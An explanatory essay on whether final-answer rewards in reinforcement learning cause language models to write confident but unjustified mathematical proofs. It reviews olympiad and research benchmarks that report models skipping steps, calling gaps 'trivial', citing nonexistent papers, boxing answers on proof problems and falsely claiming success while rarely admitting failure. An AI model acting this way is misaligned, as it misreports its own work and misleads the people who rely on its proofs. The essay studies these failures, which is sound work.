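# Final-answer rewards as a cause of confident but unjustified mathematical proofs

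## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, but they often assert steps without justifying them, put a box around an answer that nobody asked for, and declare the problem solved when it is not. One explanation is that these faults come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good attempts. In mathematics, the reward has usually depended only on the final answer.

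A small example shows why that could matter. Asked "What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers?", a solver tries a few cases (1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16), notices that the sums are squares, and answers 50² = 2,500. The answer is right, so a marker who looks only at answers would give it full credit. Suppose the task is instead "Prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², for every positive integer n", and the solver submits the same four sums with the remark that the pattern continues. This deserves almost no credit, because the statement covers infinitely many values of n and the solver has checked four. The solver still needs to show why each case leads to the next, which is that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)².

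A pattern can hold for several cases and then break. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into regions. If no three lines cross at the same spot inside the circle, one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31, not 32.

The question about 50 odd numbers is an answer problem because its solution is a number or expression to compare with a reference. The request for a proof is a proof problem because its solution is the argument. Some proof problems also have a final answer, as when an olympiad asks contestants to find all numbers with a certain property and prove that the list is complete. Papers call a solution to an answer problem a false positive if it ends in the correct answer but its argument is invalid or incomplete.

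### The stages of training

A model that writes mathematics usually goes through three kinds of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text that includes proofs. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions, so the model learns their form as well as their content. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

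The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For R1, it first fine-tuned on a few thousand worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then fine-tuned again on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

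DeepSeek also used final answers in preparing the fine-tuning data. In the first small set of worked solutions, it kept only those with correct final answers, and the prompt it used to tidy them up asked for the final answer in a box. A model can therefore learn to box its final answer by imitation as well as through reward. Comparing R1 with its base model shows the combined effects of four training stages.

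### What each reward depends on

A final-answer reward depends only on whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer. To train R1, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model had to give its answer in a set format, such as in a box, so that a simple program could find it. DeepSeek left proofs out of this training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

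A step reward, called a process reward in the literature, depends on grades for individual steps of the reasoning. A proof reward depends on a grade for the whole written proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for example, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a grading model that gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

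The meaning of "outcome reward" varies between papers. The survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes outcome reward models as checking the final answer, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses "outcome supervision" for any single score at the end of a response, which would include a grade for a whole proof.

On the question about 50 odd numbers, a final-answer reward gives a score of 1 to both the guess from four cases and the full argument. A step reward would give a lower score to the claim that the pattern continues. A proof reward would give the guess a score at or near 0.

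Developers had good reasons to base rewards on the final answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks because they resist manipulation, and for R1 DeepSeek avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks after finding that models exploit them in large-scale training. But a rule that only compares two numbers ignores the argument, so it leaves bad reasoning unpenalized even as it prevents a persuasive argument from raising the score.

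### GRPO

Much of the debate names a particular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to one problem, scores each of them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strength of the push is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

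Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If 4 of the 16 reach the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage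 is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Under a final-answer reward, every token of a response receives the same advantage. If the guess about odd numbers receives an advantage of 1.73, the words "the pattern continues" are reinforced as strongly as the correct sums before them. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades for the steps that end at or after it. A bad step can therefore lower the advantage of the tokens that led to it.

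GRPO's formula works with any reward, and Shao and colleagues ran it with a proof reward. Complaints about GRPO in this debate are therefore best read as complaints about the final-answer reward that developers usually used with it.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes three habits that need explaining, based on experts' grading of models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models assert steps they have not proved, sometimes by calling them trivial and sometimes by extending a pattern from small cases. They box a final answer on proof problems that do not call for one. They also make false completion claims, where a completion claim is a model's statement that it has proved or solved what the question asked.

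People often confuse two claims about final-answer rewards. The weak claim is that these rewards fail to teach justification and leave existing bad habits in place. The strong claim is that they make unjustified steps and false claims of completion more frequent than before training. We should expect bad proofs from a model trained this way if either claim is true, so finding them is not enough to decide between the two.

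A fair test of whether false completion claims become "more frequent" measures both the share of completion claims that are false and the number of false ones per attempt. A base model may stray from the problem before it reaches a conclusion, and so make no completion claim. Training that teaches it to finish its solutions will raise the number of completion claims, both true and false.

Both claims also assume that habits formed on answer problems carry over to proof problems. R1's reinforcement learning included no proofs, so any effect it had on R1's proofs must have carried over from other problems. The strong claim requires a habit that the reward strengthened on answer problems to appear on proof problems. The weak claim, taken as an explanation, implies that a reward that checked the reasoning on those same answer problems would have led to better proofs, which is true only if care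 learned on one kind of problem carries over to the other.

### Who has argued what

Petrov and colleagues make the most specific charge, which is that methods such as GRPO encourage models to treat every mathematical problem as one with a boxed answer. Reinforcement learning needs a final answer that a program can find, so developers tell models to box it, and the models then box answers even on olympiad problems that ask for a proof. For this one habit, the charge amounts to the strong claim. It is plausible because the box exists largely so that a program can check the answer, but DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples also contained boxes and may have contributed to the habit. Petrov and colleagues also describe models that generalise from small cases, which they note can work when a problem requires only a number, but they do not say that the reward caused this.

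Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek give two limits of final-answer rewards: a model can reach the correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and many theorem-proving tasks have no final answer to check. They write that models trained this way "still" frequently produce invalid proofs and often accept wrong proofs as valid. The word "still" fits the weak claim because it describes a fault that training failed to remove.

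*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) comes closer to the strong claim, arguing that optimising for outcomes alone can push models towards shortcuts. Its evidence is flawed reasoning behind correct answers in models already trained this way, but the same flaws could have existed before that training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, only conjectures, "without claiming causality", that a model does better under a final-answer reward if it guesses and checks than if it gives up. It names a controlled training experiment as the natural next step.

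*The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a post in the newsletter Lemmata written when OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were new, takes a milder view. It looks at one olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial. Human solutions usually begin with a routine reduction. If the polynomial has more roots than the argument needs, they keep just enough of them and prove the statement for the smaller polynomial. The author sampled two leading models dozens of times and never got this step, and asking only for preliminary observations did not produce it either. Yet when the author proposed the step and asked whether it made sense, o4-mini correctly explained why it did.

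The author tentatively suggests that such models "haven't really been trained on proofs". Pretraining shows them plenty of proofs, but predicting text was not enough to make models reason well in general. Reinforcement learning did that, using problems with short answers. Some of the ability carries over to proofs, since models of that time could solve the easier olympiad problems, but models get little practice at moves that rarely come up in short-answer problems. On this view the reward has not corrupted anything, and the weak claim is enough. This seems to me to explain the missing step better than it explains the confident tone, because a model with no practice at proofs could just as well report that it was stuck.

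The argument explains why a proof is missing a step better than why it sounds confident, since a model with no training in writing proofs could just as well output that it was stuck.

The same post raises the possibility that a badly graded proof reward is the cause instead. If a developer trained a model against a learned grader that gave high scores to proofs with jargon and steps labelled obvious, the model would learn to use these in place of justification. The author suspects that this has happened with some systems. The final-answer explanation also no longer fits every model, since Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, cite several recipes for training models on proofs.

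### Tests that separate the explanations

Causes other than final-answer rewards could also explain confident but unjustified proofs. Models may imitate human mathematicians, who also leave out steps. They may run out of room to write the full proof, or be unable to find one. Four comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

The most direct test is to give the same model the same proof problems before and after reinforcement learning. If the strong claim is true, unjustified steps and false claims of completion should become more common, while the weak claim predicts little change. If both problems became clearly rarer, both claims would be wrong for that model. R1-Zero suits this test because reinforcement learning was applied directly to its base model. R1 is a poor choice because its last training stage included rewards for helpfulness, which might encourage confident wording on their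 own.

A second comparison trains copies of one model on the same problems with the same algorithm and changes only the reward. If the copy trained with a proof reward or a step reward justifies its steps better than the copy trained with a final-answer reward, that supports the weak claim. It also counts against the idea that the model could never have written the missing steps, although the proof or step reward may have taught it some mathematics. The strong claim also requires that the copy trained with the final-answer reward justify its steps less well than the original model.

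Models that predate final-answer rewards can help show where the habits came from. If those models already skipped steps and claimed success, then the rewards did not create the habits, though they could have made them worse, and imitation of human writing becomes a more likely cause. This comparison is rougher than the first two because older models also differ from newer ones in size and training text.

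The last comparison raises the length budget, the number of tokens a model may write. If models skip steps because they lack room, a higher limit should bring the steps back. But a model that learned to be brief under a tight limit in training may stay brief after the limit is lifted, so a fair test varies the limit during training as well as when the model writes its proofs. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had a limit of 32,768 and later 65,536.

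## How often do models present unproved arguments as finished proofs?

Mathematicians who grade models' proofs by hand often find unproved arguments presented as finished ones, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the problems. On one set of final-answer problems, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered one leading 2025 model's score by about 8% and another's by almost 30%. On a smaller, harder set, none of the right answers was supported by a sound argument. The best models of 2026 prove far more, but models still rarely report being stuck.

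### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 264 attempts. All four judges had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked the attempts at each problem out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress, so the maximum score for all six problems was 42.

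| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

The top four models earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Three of the four were released after the contest, so their training data could have included solutions, but they still scored 30% or less. The other seven models made 168 attempts in total, and only one of those attempts, Grok 3's on problem 1, received full marks.

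These scores show how often the models failed to prove something, not how often they presented a failed proof as finished. An attempt that admitted it was incomplete would also score low. Petrov and colleagues report that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but they don't count the claims. They note two exceptions, both by o3 on problem 2, where it conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Of the 168 attempts by the weaker models, 167 fell short of full marks, so nearly every claim by those models to have solved a problem must have been false.

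The models skipped steps despite instructions to include all of them. Under those instructions, human judges would grade the proofs, skipping important steps would lower the grade, and stating the result was not enough. The prompt called for LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics, but not for a boxed answer. It also did not mention that the models could submit a partial solution or report that they had found no proof, which may have encouraged some of the false claims.

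The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution, and the most common kind was a logical flaw, such as an unjustified step. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" without proving it.

Other models extended a conclusion from one case to all of them. Problem 2 concerns a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Given that, for some k smaller than n, every divisor of the polynomial with degree at most k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, the task is to prove that the polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Flash Thinking assumed that all the roots were real and then chose them to be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The divisor with roots 1 to k has no zero coefficients, which contradicts the given condition, so it concluded that no polynomial with only real roots could satisfy that condition. It never addressed the general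 case, which is the whole difficulty of the problem. Its argument depends on the roots all being positive. With roots of both signs, a coefficient can be zero, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term.

Gemini 2.5 Pro filled gaps differently, by citing papers that do not exist. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, it cited works that the judges could not find. Like the word "trivial", an invented citation takes the place of a proof. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the model had internet access during training and produces plausible references without that access. They do not blame the final-answer reward.

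### Boxes on proof problems

Problem 5 asks for every positive integer k that makes the following expression an integer for all positive integers n:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

The answer is all even values of k, and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, stated this in one attempt. It then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and that the smallest solution is usually wanted, so it chose 2. It added that, strictly speaking, the correct answer was all even positive integers, but still put 2 in the box.

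This output is the best single piece of evidence for the claim that models treat every problem as one with a boxed answer, because it refers to a requirement that appears nowhere in the prompt. QwQ must have learned that requirement in training, though we can't tell from this case whether it came from the reward or from imitating worked solutions. The box itself lost QwQ few marks. QwQ averaged 0.0 out of 7 on problem 5, so the judges gave essentially no credit for its argument either.

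Models also boxed or gave final answers to problems that had no final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended one attempt at problem 1 by boxing an entire proof. Problem 6 asks for a proof that a certain way of sharing out cupcakes is always possible. In one attempt, Flash Thinking wrote that it needed further investigation to construct the correct argument, then gave "Yes" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues report that many models consistently boxed their answers, but do not say in how many of the 264 attempts this happened.

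### Right answers with unsound arguments

The USAMO results don't separate failure to solve a problem from failure to justify a solution, because a model that could not solve a problem had no sound argument to give. Problems with a final answer separate the two more clearly, because graders can set aside solutions with wrong answers and check the arguments in the rest. Those remaining solutions are exactly the ones that a final-answer reward would score as 1.

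*Right Is Not Enough* does this with a dataset called MathOlympiadEval. R1 and QwQ-32B wrote the solutions, and mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds, with a different annotator each time. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The dataset includes 146 answer problems from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, the IMO, and OpenMathReasoning, NVIDIA's collection of problems and solutions for training models. The table gives the results, with the numbers of sound arguments calculated from the published percentages.

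| Source of problems | Answer problems | Right answers | Sound arguments | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 49.6% |

Overall, 80.1% of the answers were right but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. So about half of the solutions with right answers had flawed arguments but would still have earned a full final-answer reward.

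The text of *Right Is Not Enough* says that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but its table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound reasoning. The table is more reliable because its figures agree with each other: 30 sound solutions are 57.7% of the 52 right answers and 53.6% of all 56 problems, the two percentages it reports. Therefore, 42.3% of the right answers have flawed reasoning.

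The result for the IMO problems is the most striking and also the least certain. These problems often have short answers that a solver can guess from small cases, while the proofs take hours, so we would expect many right answers without proofs. But only 13 right answers were available to examine. Even if one in five such answers had a sound argument behind it, a sample of 13 would contain no sound arguments about 5% of the time. The standard was also strict, since a single gap made a whole solution unsound, while a contest marker might have deducted only a point for it.

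### Why do two strong models differ so much?

A much larger survey, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), found that the problem varies from model to model. It collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges divided the proofs among themselves and marked 43% of them correct, under guidelines that said which small omissions to forgive. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

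The survey took 112 of its problems from contests that ask only for a final answer, and judged the arguments in the solutions that got the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores on final answers. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Roughly a third of o3's right answers therefore lacked a valid proof.

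So high scores on final answers don't necessarily come with unsound arguments. If they did, models with similar scores would have similar records on proofs. The company that made the model doesn't fully explain the difference either, since OpenAI made both o3 and o4-mini, and o4-mini did clearly better on proofs.

The implications for final-answer rewards depend on how the models were trained, and neither OpenAI nor Google has published a recipe as detailed as DeepSeek's. If both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro learned mathematics mainly from such rewards, the weak claim easily explains the gap between them. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't select for good arguments, so their quality depends on the rest of training, which differs between models. The gap is harder to reconcile with the strong claim, which predicts that the reward should have damaged both models. Google may have repaired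 the damage with later training, or Gemini may have started from a better position, but the survey provides no evidence for either explanation.

Some models may also have lost marks because they found complete arguments but wrote them up too briefly. Reasoning models do most of their work in a private chain of reasoning, and the judges marked only the write-up that followed. A model with an overly brief write-up would lose marks in the same way as one that had guessed. It would still have presented an unproved argument to its reader, but it would need to improve its writing rather than its mathematics.

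The rate also depends on the problems, so any single figure partly reflects the difficulty of the test. On the final-answer problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found more invalid proofs on harder problems, and the most in geometry. Across the high-school proof contests, the best model's share of correct proofs ranged from 92.0% on the Irish olympiad to 18.0% on the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which IMO problems are chosen.

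### How often models admit failure

The best count of admissions also comes from Dekoninck and colleagues, who examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 (less than 7%) in which the model said it could not solve the problem. Of these, 109 came from o3 and five from the other five models combined. Even o3 was more likely to produce an incorrect proof than to admit it was stuck.

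The 93% figure is an upper limit on the share in which the model explicitly claimed success, because a model can give a wrong proof without stating that the proof is complete. The difference matters little in practice, since a reader will assume that a proof without a warning is complete.

Of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 gave the largest number of correct answers without valid proofs, but it also made nearly all the admissions of failure. Skipping steps and claiming false success evidently don't always occur together, so a training method could encourage one without affecting the other. An explanation based on final-answer rewards has to account for each separately.

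Some false claims may be mistakes of judgement, in which the model does not notice the gap in its own proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked four models to mark proofs, three were less accurate on their own proofs than on those of the other models. o3 correctly marked 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with between 84.8% and 87.8% of proofs by the other three. The margins of error are about five points either way, so the gap is real but not precisely measured.

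### Olympiads since 2025

The weak olympiad results reported in 2025 are out of date. The models that *MathArena* (2025) evaluated on the July 2025 IMO scored below 40%, but unreleased systems were already doing much better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems that month and scored 35 out of 42, with former IMO medallists as graders. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, and its result was officially certified.

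One released model earned nearly full marks on the 2026 USAMO, though strong models still differed widely. The website Enterprise DNA reported scores from MathArena, an evaluation platform at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, of 95.24% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.6% for Step-3.5-Flash, an open-source model. A year earlier, the best score on the 2025 contest was 30%.

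Three models graded the proofs for those results, which would have been a serious weakness in 2025. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade attempts at that year's USAMO, it gave its own work an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave it 0.9. Model graders have improved, and GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts in Dekoninck and colleagues' study on about 90% of proofs. The 2026 scores are still less certain than grades from human experts would be.

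*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented result from the 2026 IMO. In official grading, an NVIDIA system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. The developers had trained one of its three models with a proof reward, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of final-answer rewards alone.

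The system also had a way of recognising an unfinished proof. It generated hundreds of attempts at each problem, had two of its models judge each attempt eight times each, and accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. On problems 3 and 6, no proof had passed this test when the contest ended, so the system submitted the ones it ranked highest. A contestant loses nothing by handing in a doubtful proof, so a low-scoring submission is not always a confident false claim. But the system's own judges and a separate jury of models both overestimated the total score, at about 32 points, and the entire overestimate came from problems 3 and 6.

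A stricter check catches more false proofs but also rejects more correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a proof only if it receives full marks in all 16 judgments. They used 300 proofs chosen to be hard to judge, with the separate jury's grades as the standard. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs, but it also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks in only 14 judgments raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17.0%. A counterexample refutes the optimum claimed in one of the 25 proofs that the system accepted on a set of practice problems, even though that proof received full marks in every judgment.

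The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes another test at the 2026 IMO, in which five models used AutoFyn, software that runs a model through long tasks. A proof earned 7 points if it was complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. GLM 5.2, one of the weaker models, scored 20.7 in its own company's coding software and 32.0 in AutoFyn. AutoFyn's developers have an interest in that comparison, but if it holds, the number of complete proofs a model produces can rise by half with no change in its training. Comparisons between models therefore can't show much about the effect of rewards unless the models run in the same software.

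### Research problems

On harder, research-level problems, even the strongest models that experts have graded leave many proofs incomplete. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a growing set of problems written by research mathematicians, with 77 in the current version. Models can search the web and run mathematical software, and each problem's author grades the proofs from 0 to 3. GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions for 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 32%.

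GPT-5.4 also scored 75% on follow-up questions with final answers. That score comes from 45 problems that had follow-up questions, while its 49% for proofs comes from the whole benchmark, so the difference between them doesn't measure how often its right answers lacked proofs. The follow-up questions may also be easier than the main problem. For example, one might ask for the value of a formula at a particular number when the main problem asks for the formula and its proof. On the 45 problems, the correlation between final-answer scores and proof grades was 0.51, so a good answer makes a good proof more likely but is far from ensuring one.

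The flawed proofs resemble those of 2025, but their flaws are harder to spot. Schmitt and colleagues found that a typical bad solution contains just one false claim or simplifying assumption that makes the problem much easier. The model often states confidently that it follows from a "well-known result", much as o3-mini had called essential steps trivial. Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, which could mislead a reader who compared their answers as a check. The accessible private reasoning showed no evidence that a model knew of its mistake and presented the argument anyway, but many models' private reasoning was not accessible.

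Models also rarely declined to answer. Of the 77 problems, 23 were unsolved when their authors submitted them, and models almost always attempted a definite answer even to these. They have solved one so far. The mathematicians who used the benchmark strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof. The survey doesn't report how often models admitted failure, so it is not yet known whether the newest models do so more often than the 114 times in over 1,700 that Dekoninck and colleagues counted in 2025.

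### No comparison with an untrained model

None of these surveys tested a model on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. They show that finished models often present unproved arguments as proofs, but not whether reinforcement learning changed how often this happens.

The two versions of R1 in the USAMO study, which scored 2.0 and 12.6, are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The gain shows that DeepSeek could improve a model that was poor at proofs. But both versions had already been through reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot show how the first round affected the model's proofs.

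## How could a reward for the final answer teach a model to skip justification?

A final-answer reward doesn't depend on the argument, so training reinforces lucky guesses as well as sound arguments. This alone doesn't make models guess more, because valid reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But a particular shortcut can still become more common if it succeeds more often than the model's typical attempt.

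### One group of eight responses

Suppose a model writes eight responses to an answer problem. Two reach the right answer by valid arguments, two reach it by flawed arguments, and four get it wrong. Under a final-answer reward, the four right answers score 1 and the four wrong ones score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO gives every right answer an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and every wrong answer −1. The table compares this with a proof reward that gives 1 to the valid arguments and 0 to everything else.

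| Responses | Advantage under a final-answer reward | Advantage under a proof reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 valid arguments, right answer | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 flawed arguments, right answer | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong answers | −1 | −0.58 |

GRPO applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, so it reinforces the unjustified steps in the two flawed responses with right answers. *SAEPO* (2026) notes that a related algorithm, GSPO, normally works the same way. Conversely, a response that is sound until a slip in its last line gets −1 on every token, even those in its correct steps.

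When the same words appear in both right and wrong responses, their advantages partly cancel. If "the pattern continues" appears in both flawed responses with right answers and in one wrong response, the advantages of those three responses add up to +1. If it appears in all four wrong responses instead of one, the total is −2. In general, training reinforces a habit if the responses that contain it are right more often than the group as a whole.

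The reward reinforces valid and flawed arguments equally when their answers are right, so training on this group doesn't change the ratio between them. In the simplest case, training would eventually replace the four wrong answers with right ones in the same proportions, giving four valid and four flawed arguments. Half of the right answers would still have flawed arguments, but the total number of flawed arguments would fall from six to four because the wrong answers had flawed arguments too. This outcome fits the weak claim but not the strong one.

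Training would then stop changing the model's behaviour on this problem, because eight right answers give eight advantages of zero. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the probability that a group's answers are all right or all wrong as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that an answer is right and $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% when $p$ is 50% but about 66% when $p$ is 95%. The formula does not depend on whether the arguments are valid, so a model learns less from a problem as its answers improve, even if many of its arguments are still flawed.

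On hard problems, GRPO rewards a lucky guess as much as a full argument. If only one response in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 however it reached the answer. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled several responses to each training problem and grouped the problems by how often the model got them right. Right answers with flawed reasoning were most common on the problems where the model was least accurate. So GRPO gives the largest advantages to the right answers that are most likely to have flawed reasoning.

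The original form of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, may also favour short responses, because it divides each response's update by its number of tokens. If a 200-token guess and a 2,000-token argument both reach the right answer, each token of the guess is reinforced ten times as strongly. This effect comes from the algorithm and would also occur under a proof reward. Some later recipes, including the one Ding and colleagues used, give every token in the group the same weight.

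In reasoning models, the final write-up has even less influence on the score. R1-Zero's template specified reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward placed no constraints on the reasoning beyond that layout. A model has usually settled on its answer before it starts writing the explanation for the reader, so leaving out a step there is unlikely to change the answer or the reward. This could produce the overly brief write-ups that may have lost some models marks for proofs they had found.

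### Why the answer has to be in a box

A response may contain thousands of tokens and dozens of numbers, and a box around the final answer lets the checking program find it. If the program checks only the box, a response without one receives no reward, even when its answer is right.

If one of the two valid arguments in the group of eight leaves its answer unboxed, only three responses score 1 and the mean falls to 0.375. Those three get an advantage of about +1.29, and the valid argument without a box gets −0.77, the same as the wrong answers.

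Some reward schemes score a missing answer lower than a wrong one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scheme from a reproduction of R1 that gives 1 for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one. It then adds 2 if the answer matches the reference, −1.5 if it does not, and −2 if the grading program cannot find or read it. A wrong answer in the correct format totals −0.5, while a response with no readable answer totals −1 at best. A complete proof with no final answer would therefore score lower than a wrong guess in the correct format, and so would an admission of failure.

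The best direct evidence that rewards affect whether models box their final answers comes from Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models (at most four billion parameters) on problems with numerical answers. Their default checker accepted a boxed answer or, if there was no box, the last number in the response. Models trained with this checker gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict checker that accepted only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

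The models must have been boxing answers before this training, or they could not have stopped. The experiment therefore shows that a strict reward can preserve this habit, but not that it can create it. The training and tests also used only problems that ask for a final answer, so the experiment does not show whether the strict checker made the models more likely to box something on a proof problem.

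Developers also choose training problems to suit the checker. Singh and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, and the training data for DAPO, an openly published recipe based on GRPO, has only problems with integer answers. They have good reason to do this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers' recall, the share of right answers they accept, dropped below 0.6 on a dataset with more varied forms of answer. A model trained with such a checker would get no reward for more than 40% of its right answers.

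If every training problem has a short answer that belongs in a box, a model can get the full reward either by boxing its answer when the prompt asks for a box or by boxing something on every mathematics problem. These two rules give different results only on problems that the training leaves out, such as proofs. QwQ's output stated that a USAMO problem "requires a boxed answer", although the prompt didn't ask for one. We would expect this from a model that had learned the broader rule, whether from the reward or from worked solutions.

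### Why guessing from small cases pays

On an answer problem, a solver who extends a pattern from a few small cases earns full credit whenever the pattern holds, as it does for the 50 odd numbers. A proof problem usually states the result, so checking cases only confirms what the solver has already been told.

A guess can be more likely than a derivation to give the right answer. In a hypothetical example, a derivation has ten steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, so it completes the derivation without error about 74% of the time. If extending a pattern from small cases gives the right answer on 80% of similar problems, guessing earns a higher average final-answer reward, even though only an error-free derivation could serve as a proof.

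*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A problem asked for all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy an equation. A small Qwen model tried two pairs, both of which failed at n = 1. It then proposed f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, checked this pair only at n = 1, and declared it the only solution. The answer was right, so a final-answer reward would have given the response full credit.

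The model had been through reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward. Four annotators examined its right answers with flawed reasoning and sorted the flaws into six kinds, with 131 instances in total:

| Flaw | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 |
| Jumping to a correct result with no derivation | 21 |
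| Assuming something unproved that happens to be true | 18 |
| Making an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

Many of these flaws are omissions that made no difference to the answer. For instance, a model might divide by x without ruling out x = 0, on a problem where x turns out to be 2. Or it might assume correctly, but without proof, that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. A strict marker would want both gaps filled, but filling them would not have raised a final-answer reward.

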